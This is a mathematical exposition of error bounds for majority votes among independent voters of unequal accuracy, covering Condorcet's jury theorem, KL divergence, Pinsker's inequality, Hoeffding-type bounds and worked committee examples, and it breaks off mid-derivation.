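# Error bounds for majority votes by independent voters of unequal accuracy

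## What is the problem, and what does one need to know to follow the answer?

When a group answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote, it sometimes picks the wrong answer. How often this happens depends on the size of the group and how accurate its members are. Mathematicians have studied that dependence since 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his *Essai* on the probability of decisions reached by vote. Its best-known result, Condorcet's jury theorem, concerns voters who are all equally accurate, but members of real groups rarely are. For example, a panel of doctors reading the same scan may include a specialist and a trainee. The question is how likely such a mixed panel is to be wrong, and how quickly that probability shrinks as more doctors join.

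Condorcet wrote v for the probability that a voter decides correctly and e for the probability that the voter decides wrongly, and he mostly used a single v for everyone. But according to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, the fourth part of Condorcet's *Essai* already considers voters whose chances of being right differ within a single decision, as well as voters who influence one another.

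### The model

Each of n voters votes for one of two answers. Voter i votes for the correct answer with probability p_i, the voter's accuracy (called "competence" in much of the literature). The edge of voter i is γ_i = p_i − 1/2, which is how much more accurate the voter is than a coin toss. The average accuracy p̄ is the mean of the p_i. A simple majority counts every vote equally. The group error is the probability that the collective decision is wrong.

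The model makes the usual assumption that votes are independent given the truth, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, knowing how one person voted gives no information about how another voted. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, point out that one answer is often easier to recognise than the other. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, jurors will tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent, even if they never speak. Holding the truth fixed removes this source of correlation, but not the correlation caused by a misleading witness whom all the jurors heard, which is a harder problem. The model here also gives each voter the same accuracy whichever answer is correct. With that addition, independence given the truth is equivalent to plain independence of the voters' errors.

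A second assumption is that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, make it too. They regard it as mild because one can easily estimate from data how often each answer is correct, and they consider only independence a real restriction. The assumption doesn't affect the error of a simple majority, which is the same whichever answer is correct, but it does affect which rule is best. If one answer were 99% likely before anybody voted, the best rule would sometimes overrule the majority.

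Ties can occur when n is even. Berend and Kontorovich count a tie as an error, and this report does the same unless stated otherwise. Under this convention, two voters with accuracy 0.6 produce a correct majority only if both are right, which happens with probability 0.36. Their group error is therefore 0.64, although either of them alone would err with probability 0.4. If a fair coin breaks ties instead, the group error is exactly 0.4. The second voter doesn't help under either rule, which is why theorems on the subject usually keep n odd and add voters two at a time.

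### Condorcet's theorem for equal voters

Suppose every voter has the same accuracy p, greater than 1/2 and less than 1, and n is odd. Condorcet's theorem makes two claims:

- The group error falls each time two voters join.
- The group error tends to zero as n grows without limit.

The first claim has a short proof. Write n = 2m + 1 and let two more people vote. They can change the outcome only if the existing margin is a single vote. If the group was about to be wrong by one vote, the newcomers rescue it when both are right. If it was about to be right by one vote, they spoil it when both are wrong. Let C(n, m) be the number of ways to choose which m of the n voters are right. The probability of a rescue is then C(n, m) p^m (1 − p)^(m+1) · p², and the probability of a spoiling is C(n, m) p^(m+1) (1 − p)^m · (1 − p)². Subtracting the second from the first gives the net gain:

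C(n, m) · p^(m+1) · (1 − p)^(m+1) · (2p − 1)

Every factor is positive when p exceeds 1/2, so extra voters lower the error. When p is below 1/2, the last factor is negative and extra voters raise it. With p = 0.6, going from one voter to three lowers the error by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, from 0.4 to 0.352. Two more voters lower it to about 0.317. Dietrich and Spiekermann remark that a proof of this formula is hard to find in print. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) had the same complaint and wrote out a full proof in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*.

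The second claim follows from the law of large numbers. As the number of voters grows, the fraction of correct votes settles near p, which is above one half, so a wrong majority becomes less and less likely. Mathematicians knew this law before 1785, so *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) treats the first claim as Condorcet's new contribution.

Neither claim gives the rate at which the error falls. In a group of 101 voters, the error is about 0.02 if each voter has accuracy 0.6, but about 0.42, hardly better than tossing a coin, if each has accuracy 0.51. The theorem applies equally to both groups. A rate has to be derived separately, and how tight the resulting bound is depends heavily on the tool used. Shteingart and colleagues prove the second claim with Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity strays far from its mean.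 Their proof also gives an upper bound on the error that shrinks like 1/n. For 101 voters at accuracy 0.6, that bound is 0.24, about twelve times the true error.

The theorem also depends on the voters being equally accurate. Suppose two voters who toss coins join one voter of accuracy 0.9. The majority is right if the first voter is right and at least one coin agrees (0.9 × 0.75), or if the first voter is wrong and both coins are right (0.1 × 0.25), which gives a total probability of 0.7. Adding the two voters therefore triples the probability of error from 0.1 to 0.3, even though no voter in the group is less accurate than a coin toss.

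### An example committee, and why its exact error is awkward

The members of a five-person committee have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, an average of 0.7. What is the committee's group error under a simple majority?

The direct way to find out is to list every pattern of right and wrong votes. Each voter is either right or wrong, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 patterns, and because the votes are independent, the probability of a pattern is a product with one factor for each voter. The pattern in which the two best voters are right and the other three wrong has probability

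0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0432.

The group errs in the 16 patterns with at most two correct votes. Their probabilities sum to 0.0012 for no correct votes, 0.0214 for exactly one and 0.1274 for exactly two, so the group error is 0.15.

The fifth voter has accuracy 0.5, so its vote carries no information and only breaks ties. The other four voters, with a fair coin to settle ties, would also err with probability 0.15. The committee also does worse than its best member, who errs with probability 0.1. Counting all votes equally wastes some of what the better voters know, which is the reason to consider weighted votes.

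For n voters there are 2^n patterns, which is more than 10^15 for fifty voters. When all accuracies are equal, every pattern with the same number of correct votes has the same probability, so the sum reduces to at most n + 1 terms. This doesn't work for unequal accuracies, because patterns with the same number of correct votes can then have different probabilities.

For a simple majority, a computer can avoid this large sum by adding the voters one at a time and keeping track only of how many votes are correct so far, which takes roughly n² steps. So the size of the sum is only part of the difficulty, and perhaps the lesser part. The result is a number for one particular list of accuracies. It does not show how the error depends on the accuracies or what happens as the group grows, and someone who knows only the average accuracy can't use it. The shortcut also fails in general when votes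 have unequal weights, because almost every pattern of votes can then have a different total. The goal is a short formula in a few summary quantities that is guaranteed to lie above the true error, or below it, and preferably close to it.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

A simple majority errs when half or fewer of the votes are correct. In a group with average accuracy 0.7, one expects about 70% of the votes to be correct, so an error requires that share to fall to the 50% expected from a fair coin, or lower. To bound the group error, one therefore needs a measure of how unlikely it is that a coin with one bias gives results typical of a coin with another.

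The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, it is

D(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. To see what the formula measures, toss the first coin, and after each toss take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of that result under a and its probability under b. This is the evidence the toss provides that the coin is a and not b. D(a‖b) is the average evidence per toss. It is zero when a = b and positive otherwise, and over n independent tosses it adds up to n · D(a‖b). For distributions with more than two outcomes, the definition is the corresponding sum over all outcomes.

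Here is the value for a fair coin against one with the example committee's average accuracy:

D(0.5‖0.7) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) = −0.1682 + 0.2554 = 0.0872.

The order of the arguments matters. Swapping them gives D(0.7‖0.5) = 0.0823, which is close but not equal, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. (Some texts use logarithms to base 2, among them Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, and their formulas then carry extra factors of ln 2.)

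### Total variation distance and Pinsker's inequality

Total variation distance is a more direct way to compare two distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For two coins with chances a and b of heads, it is |a − b|, so a fair coin and a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads are at distance 0.2. As Tulsiani explains, if a test uses a single sample to tell two distributions apart, its true positive rate minus its false positive rate is at most the total variation distance between them.

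Pinsker's inequality links the two measures. In its general form,

total variation distance ≤ √(D/2),

and for two coins, after squaring and rearranging,

D(a‖b) ≥ 2(a − b)².

For the coins above, the first form gives an upper bound of √(0.0872/2) ≈ 0.209 on the distance, which is 0.2. The second gives a lower bound of 0.08 on the divergence, which is 0.0872.

For majority votes, the most important case compares a fair coin with a coin of probability p = 1/2 + γ. Substituting a = 1/2 and b = 1/2 + γ into the definition gives D(1/2‖p) = −½ ln(1 − 4γ²). The series −ln(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … holds for x between 0 and 1, and setting x = 4γ² gives D(1/2‖p) = 2γ² + 4γ⁴ + (32/3)γ⁶ + …. No term is negative, so D(1/2‖p) ≥ 2γ² = 2(p − 1/2)². If p is 0 or 1, the divergence is infinite and the inequality still holds.

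Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives an argument for two arbitrary coins, taken from lecture notes by Yihong Wu. D(a‖b) is the integral of (a − x)/(x(1 − x)) from x = b to x = a. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, replacing the denominator by 1/4 cannot increase the integral, and the new integral equals 2(a − b)². The general form follows by choosing an event and treating each distribution as a coin that lands heads when the event occurs. Ignoring all other detail cannot increase the KL divergence, so the two-coin inequality applies to every event, including the one whose probability differs most between the two distributions.

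The name is not quite fair. Canonne notes that Pinsker proved a weaker version and Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently found the best constant. But according to *A historical perspective on Schützenberger-Pinsker inequalities*, Marcel-Paul Schützenberger had already proved the inequality with that constant in his 1953 doctoral thesis.

Pinsker's inequality replaces a logarithm by a square, and one pays for this in accuracy. How much depends on the edge:

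| Accuracy p | D(1/2‖p) | Pinsker's floor, 2(p − 1/2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0204 | 0.0200 |
| 0.7 | 0.0872 | 0.0800 |
| 0.8 | 0.2231 | 0.1800 |
| 0.9 | 0.5108 | 0.3200 |
| 0.99 | 1.6145 | 0.4802 |

The loss is negligible near a coin toss, and Canonne uses this family of coins to show that the constant 2 is the best possible, because the ratio of D(1/2‖p) to γ² tends to 2 as the edge shrinks to zero. At accuracy 0.99, the lower bound is less than a third of the true divergence. The square-root form also becomes uninformative once D exceeds 2, because its upper bound √(D/2) then exceeds 1, which a total variation distance never does. Divergence adds up over independent tosses, so the coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7 reach that point after 23 tosses.

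In return, the square is much easier to handle. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a bound that keeps the KL divergence is always at least as tight as one that relaxes it, but no formula recovers the unknown probability from the divergence, so one has to find it numerically. Pinsker's inequality, by contrast, allows a direct calculation. If D(1/2‖p) is at most 0.08, then 2γ² is at most 0.08, so the edge γ is at most 0.2.

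## How fast does the error of a simple majority fall when voters differ?

Condorcet's second claim survives when voters differ. If the average accuracy p̄ stays at a fixed value above 1/2, the group error still tends to zero as the group grows. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state this version of the jury theorem and credit it to papers from 1989. Like the original, it gives no rate. The rate takes a few more lines of algebra, which lead to this chain:

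group error ≤ (2√(p̄(1 − p̄)))^n = exp(−n · D(1/2‖p̄)) ≤ exp(−2n(p̄ − 1/2)²), whenever p̄ > 1/2.

Computer scientists usually call this standard argument a Chernoff bound. *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (Pelekis, Ramon and Wang, 2015) names it after Sergei Bernstein and Wassily Hoeffding, who used Bernstein's method and published the general result in 1963.

### The derivation

Let the margin be the number of correct votes minus the number of wrong votes. A simple majority errs when the margin is zero or negative. For any number t with 0 < t ≤ 1, the quantity t raised to the power of the margin is always positive, and it is at least 1 when the majority errs. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an error is therefore at most the expected value of this quantity.

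The expected value is easy to compute. A correct vote multiplies the quantity by t, and a wrong vote multiplies it by 1/t. Voter i does the former with probability p_i and the latter with probability 1 − p_i, so the voter's average contribution is p_i t + (1 − p_i)/t. Because the votes are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of these averages:

group error ≤ ∏ (p_i t + (1 − p_i)/t).

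This is the Markov bound. It holds for every t between 0 and 1, so we can choose the t that makes it smallest. The bound still depends on each voter's accuracy, and when the accuracies differ, the best t generally has no simple formula.

The next step removes the individual accuracies. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means says that the product of n positive numbers is at most the nth power of their average, with equality only when all the numbers are the same. Each factor is a linear function of p_i, so the average of the factors is the factor of an average voter:

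∏ (p_i t + (1 − p_i)/t) ≤ (p̄ t + (1 − p̄)/t)^n.

The bound now depends on the voters only through p̄ and n, so only the choice of t remains. The derivative of p̄ t + (1 − p̄)/t is p̄ − (1 − p̄)/t², which is zero at t = √((1 − p̄)/p̄). At this value both terms equal √(p̄(1 − p̄)), so the bound becomes (2√(p̄(1 − p̄)))^n. This equals exp(−n · D(1/2‖p̄)), the KL bound, because D(1/2‖p̄) = −½ ln(4p̄(1 − p̄)). The bound makes precise the idea that an error requires a group with average accuracy p̄ to produce results typical of fair coins.

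The last step is to apply Pinsker's inequality, D(1/2‖p̄) ≥ 2(p̄ − 1/2)², which turns the KL bound into the Pinsker bound, exp(−2n(p̄ − 1/2)²). Many authors skip the KL bound and quote the popular form of Hoeffding's inequality: the mean of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by s or more, in a given direction, with probability at most exp(−2ns²). For a majority vote, s is p̄ − 1/2, which gives the Pinsker bound again. Pelekis and colleagues point out that this popular form is a loosened version of Hoeffding's first theorem, which for a majority vote is exactly the KL bound.

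Hoeffding's theorem also covers graded reports. Suppose each voter reports a degree of confidence in the correct answer, between 0 and 1, and the group adopts whichever answer has average confidence above one half. If p_i is the expected confidence of voter i, the KL bound holds unchanged. Because powers of t are convex functions of the exponent, replacing a graded report with an all-or-nothing vote of the same mean can only raise the expected value used in Markov's inequality. All-or-nothing votes are therefore the worst case.

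### Only the average has to exceed one half

The derivation does not require each voter to be better than a coin toss. It uses the condition p̄ > 1/2 only to ensure that the best t is less than 1. If p̄ is below 1/2, the formula gives a t above 1, which Markov's inequality does not allow here. The best permitted choice is then t = 1, which gives the trivial bound of 1.

Suppose that in a group of 100 voters, 60 have accuracy 0.9 and 40 have accuracy 0.2, which is far worse than chance. The average accuracy is still 0.62, so the KL bound on the group error is 0.051 and the Pinsker bound is 0.056. Someone who knew only the average accuracy of the 100 voters could therefore guarantee a group error of at most about 5%.

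*Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (Li, Yu and Zhou, 2013) gives the Pinsker bound in this form for online workers who label images. It also shows that if the average accuracy p̄ is below 1/2, the probability of a wrong decision is at least 1 − exp(−2n(p̄ − 1/2)²). This follows from the same derivation with right and wrong exchanged. A large group with an average accuracy of 0.45 is almost certain to be wrong, even if some of its members are excellent.

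Their model also allows for missing votes, which are normal in crowdsourcing. If each worker labels a given image with probability q, their exponent becomes 2nq²(p̄ − 1/2)². The factor q² makes the bound weak when q is small. With 1,000 workers, q = 0.1 and an average accuracy of 0.6, an image receives about 100 votes, yet the bound on the error is still 0.82. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) gives an alternative bound that uses the fact that a vote has small variance when it is usually missing. In this example, that bound is 0.15.

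One can also go back to the Markov bound. A missing vote leaves the margin alone and so multiplies the quantity by 1. The average factor becomes 1 − q + q(p̄ t + (1 − p̄)/t), and at the best t the bound is

(1 − q + 2q√(p̄(1 − p̄)))^n,

or 0.13 here. A full group of exactly 100 voters has a KL bound of 0.13 as well, so the randomness in who votes costs very little. The apparent penalty came from the inequality and not from the missing votes.

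### J, the exact exponent for a simple majority

Before averaging, the Markov bound still takes account of how the voters differ. Write it at its best t as exp(−nJ), where

J = −min (1/n) Σ ln(p_i t + (1 − p_i)/t), with the minimum over 0 < t ≤ 1.

The logarithm of the bound falls by J per voter. J is at least D(1/2‖p̄), because averaging the factors never lowers the bound. J equals D(1/2‖p̄) when all voters have the same accuracy.

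J is positive, and the bound therefore falls, exactly when the average accuracy p̄ exceeds 1/2. At t = 1 every factor is 1. Lowering t slightly, to 1 − s, changes factor i to about 1 − (2p_i − 1)s, so the product drops below 1 if the sum of the terms 2p_i − 1 is positive, which means p̄ > 1/2. If the sum is zero or negative, by convexity no smaller t brings the product below 1. Beyond their average, the individual accuracies affect only how fast the bound falls.

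The difference between J and the KL exponent can be large. In the group with 60 voters at 0.9 and 40 at 0.2, J is 0.059 and the KL exponent D(1/2‖0.62) is 0.030, so averaging the accuracies roughly halves the exponent. The Markov bound is 0.0027, the KL bound is 0.051, and the true error is about 0.0005.

An upper bound can always turn out to be pessimistic, so it matters that J cannot be improved. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, prove that the error of a simple majority equals exp(−(1 + o(1)) nJ), where o(1) stands for a term that tends to zero as the group grows. J is therefore the true error exponent, in the sense that no larger number could take its place. (They also show that J is at most the exponent of the optimally weighted rule.)

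Their theorem has three conditions:

- No accuracy exceeds 1 − ρ, where ρ is a positive number that may shrink as the group grows.
- ρ² times the sum of all the p_i(1 − p_i) grows without limit.
- |ln ρ| is small compared with √n · J.

These conditions are fairly mild. If every accuracy lies between two fixed limits, such as 0.05 and 0.95, then ρ can stay constant and the sum grows in proportion to n, so the second condition holds. The third then requires only that J shrink more slowly than 1/√n. An average accuracy fixed above 1/2 guarantees this, since J is at least 2(p̄ − 1/2)². The conditions exclude groups whose members become nearly infallible too quickly as n grows, or whose joint advantage over a coin toss fades too quickly.

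The upper half of the theorem is the Markov bound. For the lower half one has to show that errors really do happen about that often, and the proof uses a change of probabilities. Take each pattern of votes, multiply its probability by t raised to its margin, and divide by the Markov bound so that the total is 1 again. The result describes a new group of independent voters in which voter i has accuracy

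p_i t / (p_i t + (1 − p_i)/t).

At the best t, these new accuracies average exactly 1/2. For the example committee, the best t is 0.621, and the accuracies fall from 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.78, 0.61, 0.47, 0.37 and 0.28.

In the new group, the vote margin roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero with a width of order √n. With probability at least 1/4, the majority is therefore wrong by no more than two standard deviations. To get the probability of these cases in the original group, we multiply by the Markov bound, exp(−nJ), and by a further factor no smaller than exp(−c√n), where c depends on t. The true error is therefore at least ¼ exp(−nJ − c√n). For large n, c√n is negligible compared with nJ, so the exponent is J.

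Gao and colleagues do not count ties as errors, but the result is the same if ties are counted. Counting them can only raise the error, so the lower bound still applies, and the Markov bound already includes ties.

When all voters have the same accuracy p, J equals D(1/2‖p), so the KL exponent is exact. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, use a different method, Sanov's theorem on rare events, to find that the nth root of the error tends to 2√(p(1 − p)) in this case.

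### What each step loses

All three bounds are poor for the example committee, whose true error is 0.15. The table also shows a group of 100 voters, twenty with each of the committee's five accuracies.

| | Exponent per voter | 5 voters | 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error | | 0.15 | 0.000008 |
| Markov bound at its best t | 0.0976 | 0.614 | 0.000057 |
| KL bound | 0.0872 | 0.647 | 0.00016 |
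| Pinsker bound | 0.0800 | 0.670 | 0.00034 |

With five voters, Markov's inequality causes nearly all the loss. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the committee erred with a smooth quantity that is too large in every case except a tie. At t = 0.621, a committee that is wrong by one vote counts as 1.61 errors, by three votes as 4.18, and by five as 10.9. This inflates the true error of 0.15 to 0.308. Committees that are right, which should count as zero, add another 0.306. A correct majority of 3 to 2 still counts as 0.62 of an error.

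Averaging the factors adds much less to the bound. The KL bound uses t = 0.655, the best value for five voters of accuracy 0.7. At that t, the five factors are 0.742, 0.829, 0.917, 1.004 and 1.091. The last two belong to the weakest voters and are above 1, so they raise the Markov bound. The product of all five factors is 0.618, while the fifth power of their average is 0.647. Pinsker's inequality then raises the bound from 0.647 to 0.670.

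The order reverses in large groups. Averaging and Pinsker's inequality each reduce the exponent, so the error they introduce into the bound grows exponentially with the number of voters. Markov's inequality leaves the exponent intact and loosens the bound by a factor that grows only like √n. For 1,000 voters with the same mix of accuracies, Markov's inequality overstates the error by a factor of about 23. Averaging then multiplies the bound by about 35,000, and Pinsker's inequality by another 1,300. None of these formulas is likely to help much with a small panel, so it is better to compute the error exactly. Someone with a large and very mixed group should avoid averaging too early.

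These factors are large, but they apply to errors that are already very small. Someone planning a vote usually wants to know how many voters are enough, and that number depends on the logarithm of the bound.

### How many voters for a given error?

To guarantee an error of at most ε, the KL bound needs n ≥ ln(1/ε)/D(1/2‖p̄) and the Pinsker bound needs n ≥ ln(1/ε)/(2(p̄ − 1/2)²). Under the second formula, halving the average edge p̄ − 1/2 quadruples the number of voters needed, while squaring the target error, say from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles it. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) also simplifies the KL bound to an inverse-square law, for a majority vote among identical classifiers that each see a single data point.

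The next table uses a target error of 1%. The last column gives the exact size of the smallest group of identical voters that meets the target.

| Accuracy | Voters by KL | Voters by Pinsker | Voters in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 226 | 231 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

At accuracy 0.6, the KL and Pinsker bounds both overstate the required group size by about 70%, so the choice between them hardly matters. At 0.99, a single voter meets the target. The KL bound gives three voters, which is tolerable, but the Pinsker bound gives ten because its exponent can never exceed 1/2, while the true exponent grows without limit as p approaches 1.

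Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023), in *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification*, study votes among several answers. The counts for different answers depend on one another, so the paper replaces them with independent Poisson variables. For two answers, the resulting exponent is (√p − √(1 − p))², or 1 − 2√(p(1 − p)). At accuracy 0.9 this is 0.40, which is better than Pinsker's 0.32 but below the exact 0.511. The method is useful for three or more answers but unnecessary for a yes-or-no vote.

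### The missing factor

The KL bound gives 226 voters when 133 are enough because it lacks a factor of order 1/√n that the true error contains. Its exponent is exact for identical voters, but the exponent describes only the exponential part of the decline.

For identical voters one can see this factor directly. The net gain from adding two voters to a group of n = 2m + 1 is C(n, m) · (p(1 − p))^(m+1) · (2p − 1), the formula behind Condorcet's first claim. Since the error eventually falls to zero, the present error must equal the sum of all the gains still to come. Each of those gains is less than 4p(1 − p) times the one before, so a geometric series bounds their sum. The number C(n, m) is at most 2^n/√(π(n + 1)/2), and this is where the square root enters. Putting the pieces together gives, for odd n and edge γ = p − 1/2,

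group error ≤ exp(−(n + 1) · D(1/2‖p)) / (2γ√(2π(n + 1))).

At accuracy 0.6, this formula gives 139 voters as enough for an error of at most 1%, close to the true minimum of 133. At accuracy 0.9, it gives five, which is the true minimum.

The change of probabilities also explains the factor. With identical voters, the reweighted voters are fair coins. The true error is the KL bound times a sum over all wrong outcomes, in which a loss by k votes contributes its fair-coin probability times t^k. Since t^k shrinks quickly as k grows, only narrow losses contribute much. Among n fair coins, any particular narrow result has a probability of about √(2/(πn)), because the margin spreads over a range of width √n. Markov's inequality in effect replaces this sum by 1.

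Such a factor matters less as the target error gets smaller. For an error of one in a million at accuracy 0.6, the KL bound gives 677 voters and about 550 are actually needed, so the excess falls from 70% to a little over 20%.

Recovering the factor for unequal voters is harder. According to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand supplied a correction of the right order in *The missing factor in Hoeffding's inequalities*. The correction is awkward to use because it contains a constant K whose value nobody seems to have worked out. Pelekis and colleagues report that Talagrand thought a fairly small value possible and left the computation to others. The result also holds for a majority vote only when the average edge is at least K/n and at most p̄(1 − p̄)/K, so without knowing K one cannot tell whether a given group qualifies.

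Staying closer to the original method does not help either. Bentkus shows that Hoeffding's bounds are the best possible among those that are products with one factor per voter. Pelekis and colleagues similarly prove that the bound does not improve if the powers of t in the Markov step are replaced by any function from a broad class that still lets the bound split into a product. The factor 1/√n is a property of the group as a whole, so a bound in product form cannot capture it.

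Bentkus compares the real group with a group of identical voters that has the same size and average accuracy. The probability that at least half of the real votes are wrong is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the same probability for the identical voters. The error of the identical group is easy to compute exactly and contains the factor 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so the bound for the real group contains this factor too. With an average accuracy of 0.6, any mix of 177 independent voters has an error of at most 1%, while guaranteeing the same error with the KL bound takes 226 voters.

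For more accurate groups, Pelekis and colleagues replace e with a multiplier that depends on the average accuracy. For large groups it is close to p̄/(2p̄ − 1), which is smaller than e once p̄ exceeds about 0.61 and approaches 1 for very accurate voters. A majority of five voters who each have accuracy 0.7 errs with probability 0.163. The example committee has the same average, so multiplying 0.163 by e gives Bentkus's bound of 0.443 for its error. The multiplier from Pelekis and colleagues is 1.4 for this size and average, which gives 0.228. This is much closer to the true error of 0.15 than the KL bound of 0.647, although both use only the number of voters and their average accuracy. With an average of 0.9, the multiplier for five voters is 1.08, so any five independent voters with that average have a majority error of at most 0.0093. The KL bound guarantees an error of at most 1% only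 for ten or more voters.

These multipliers hold even for the worst mix of accuracies, but they don't show whether a group of unequal voters ever errs more often than its counterpart of identical voters. The example committee errs slightly less often, with an error probability of 0.15 compared with 0.163.

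## Does inequality among voters help or hurt a simple majority?

The example committee's small advantage over five identical voters grows in relative terms with the size of the group. With 100 voters in the same mix, the error is 0.000008, compared with 0.000022 for 100 voters who all have accuracy 0.7. Averaging the accuracies can likewise only raise the Markov bound.

A group with a smaller upper bound on its error can still have a larger error. For example, three voters with accuracies 1, 0.4 and 0.2 have an average accuracy of 0.533 and a Markov bound of 0.987, compared with 0.993 for three voters who all have accuracy 0.533. But the mixed group is wrong when both weaker voters are wrong, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, while the equal-accuracy group is wrong with probability 0.45.

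If voters are added in the same proportions, with an average accuracy above 1/2, the mixed group has the larger exponent J and so errs less once the groups are large enough. This argument doesn't show how large they must be, so a comparison for a particular group needs a theorem about the error itself.

### Hoeffding's theorem of 1956

Seven years before publishing the inequality that now carries his name, Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, studied what happens when the success probabilities of independent trials vary around a fixed average. Let X be the number of correct votes in a mixed group, and let Y be the number in a group of identical voters with the same size and average accuracy. For any whole numbers b and c with b ≤ np̄ ≤ c, Hoeffding proved that

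P(b ≤ X ≤ c) ≥ P(b ≤ Y ≤ c).

Any range of results that includes np̄, the expected number of correct votes, is at least as likely in the mixed group as in the uniform one. The two probabilities are equal only if all the accuracies are the same or the range runs from 0 to n.

For odd n, a simple majority is right when the number of correct votes lies between (n + 1)/2 and n. This range includes np̄ when np̄ ≥ (n + 1)/2, or equivalently when

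p̄ ≥ 1/2 + 1/(2n).

The mixed group is at least as accurate as the identical one when its expected number of correct votes is at least a bare majority. The example committee meets this condition because its expected number is 3.5 and a bare majority is 3.

Philip Boland's *Majority Systems and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1989) used Hoeffding's theorem to show that a mixed group that meets this condition is more accurate than its average member. The mixed group does at least as well as a group of identical voters of accuracy p̄, which by Condorcet's theorem does better than a single voter of accuracy p̄. Kanazawa's *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1998) stated the direct comparison between mixed and identical groups.

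The theorem also improves the guarantees based on average accuracy alone. If five independent voters have an average accuracy of 0.9, their majority is wrong with probability at most 0.0086. With an average accuracy of 0.6, the majority of 133 identical voters is wrong at most 1% of the time, so the same is true of any mix of 133 independent voters with that average. With the factor of e in Bentkus's bound, the same guarantee required 177 voters. That factor is unnecessary for yes-or-no votes whenever Hoeffding's condition holds, but it still applies to graded reports of confidence, which the 1956 theorem does not cover.

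Inequality hurts a group whose average accuracy is low. If p̄ is at most 1/2 − 1/(2n), swapping right and wrong in the theorem shows that the mixed group errs at least as often as the identical one. Inequality also hurts when the rule requires at least one more correct vote than the expected number. If the example committee must be unanimous to adopt the correct answer, it succeeds with probability 0.151, while five voters at 0.7 succeed with probability 0.168.

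Kanazawa also claimed that a group under a supermajority rule beats its average member as long as the members' average accuracy exceeds the required fraction of votes by a small margin. *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules* (Fey, 2001) shows that this is wrong. A hundred voters who each have accuracy 0.673 satisfy Kanazawa's condition for a two-thirds rule, but as a group they decide correctly with probability only 0.575. The result for simple majorities is unaffected.

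When n is even and ties count as wrong, a correct majority needs n/2 + 1 votes, so the condition becomes p̄ ≥ 1/2 + 1/n. With two voters, inequality always hurts under this rule, because both must be right and the product of two accuracies with a fixed average is largest when they are equal. For example, voters with accuracies 0.9 and 0.3 are both right with probability 0.27, compared with 0.36 for two voters with accuracy 0.6.

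### Unequal voters give a steadier count

The number of correct votes has variance Σ p_i(1 − p_i). Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, write it in a form that separates the average from the inequality:

variance = np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p_i − p̄)².

The term np̄(1 − p̄) is the variance of the number of correct votes when all voters are equally accurate, and inequality lowers the variance below this value. A voter with accuracy 0.9 is more predictable than one with accuracy 0.5, whose vote is as unpredictable as possible. Spreading accuracies around a fixed average therefore makes the number of correct votes more predictable.

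For the example committee, the variance falls from 1.05 to 1.05 − 0.10 = 0.95. The expected number of correct votes stays at 3.5, and the losing results become less likely:

| Correct votes | Five voters at 0.7 | Example committee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0284 | 0.0214 |
| 2 | 0.1323 | 0.1274 |
| Total error | 0.163 | 0.150 |

The same mechanism explains why the voters with accuracies 1, 0.4 and 0.2 do badly. The variance of their number of correct votes is 0.40, compared with 0.75 for three voters at 0.533, but they average only 1.6 correct votes and need 2. The identical voters are all wrong with probability 0.10 and all right with probability 0.15. In the mixed group, those probabilities fall to 0 and 0.08, so one or two correct votes become more likely. The majority is wrong when exactly one vote is correct, which has probability 0.48 in the mixed group and 0.35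 in the identical one.

Variance alone doesn't prove the theorem, since two distributions with the same mean and variance can have different chances of falling below a threshold. Hoeffding proved a stronger result about spread, that the expected value of any strictly convex function of the number of correct votes is largest when all voters are equally accurate. The averaging step behind the KL bound is a special case. But the function that equals 1 for a losing count and 0 for a winning one is not convex, so the error probability needs a separate argument.

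### Changing two accuracies at a time

The basic step of the proof changes the accuracies of two voters, i and j, while keeping their sum fixed. Suppose n is odd. Among the other n − 2 voters, let A be the probability that correct votes outnumber incorrect ones by exactly one, and B the probability that incorrect votes outnumber correct ones by exactly one. In every other case the margin is at least three votes, so voters i and j can't change the outcome.

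If the others are right by one vote, the group is right unless both i and j are wrong. If the others are wrong by one vote, the group is right only if both i and j are right. Working out these cases gives

group accuracy = constant − (A − B) · p_i p_j,

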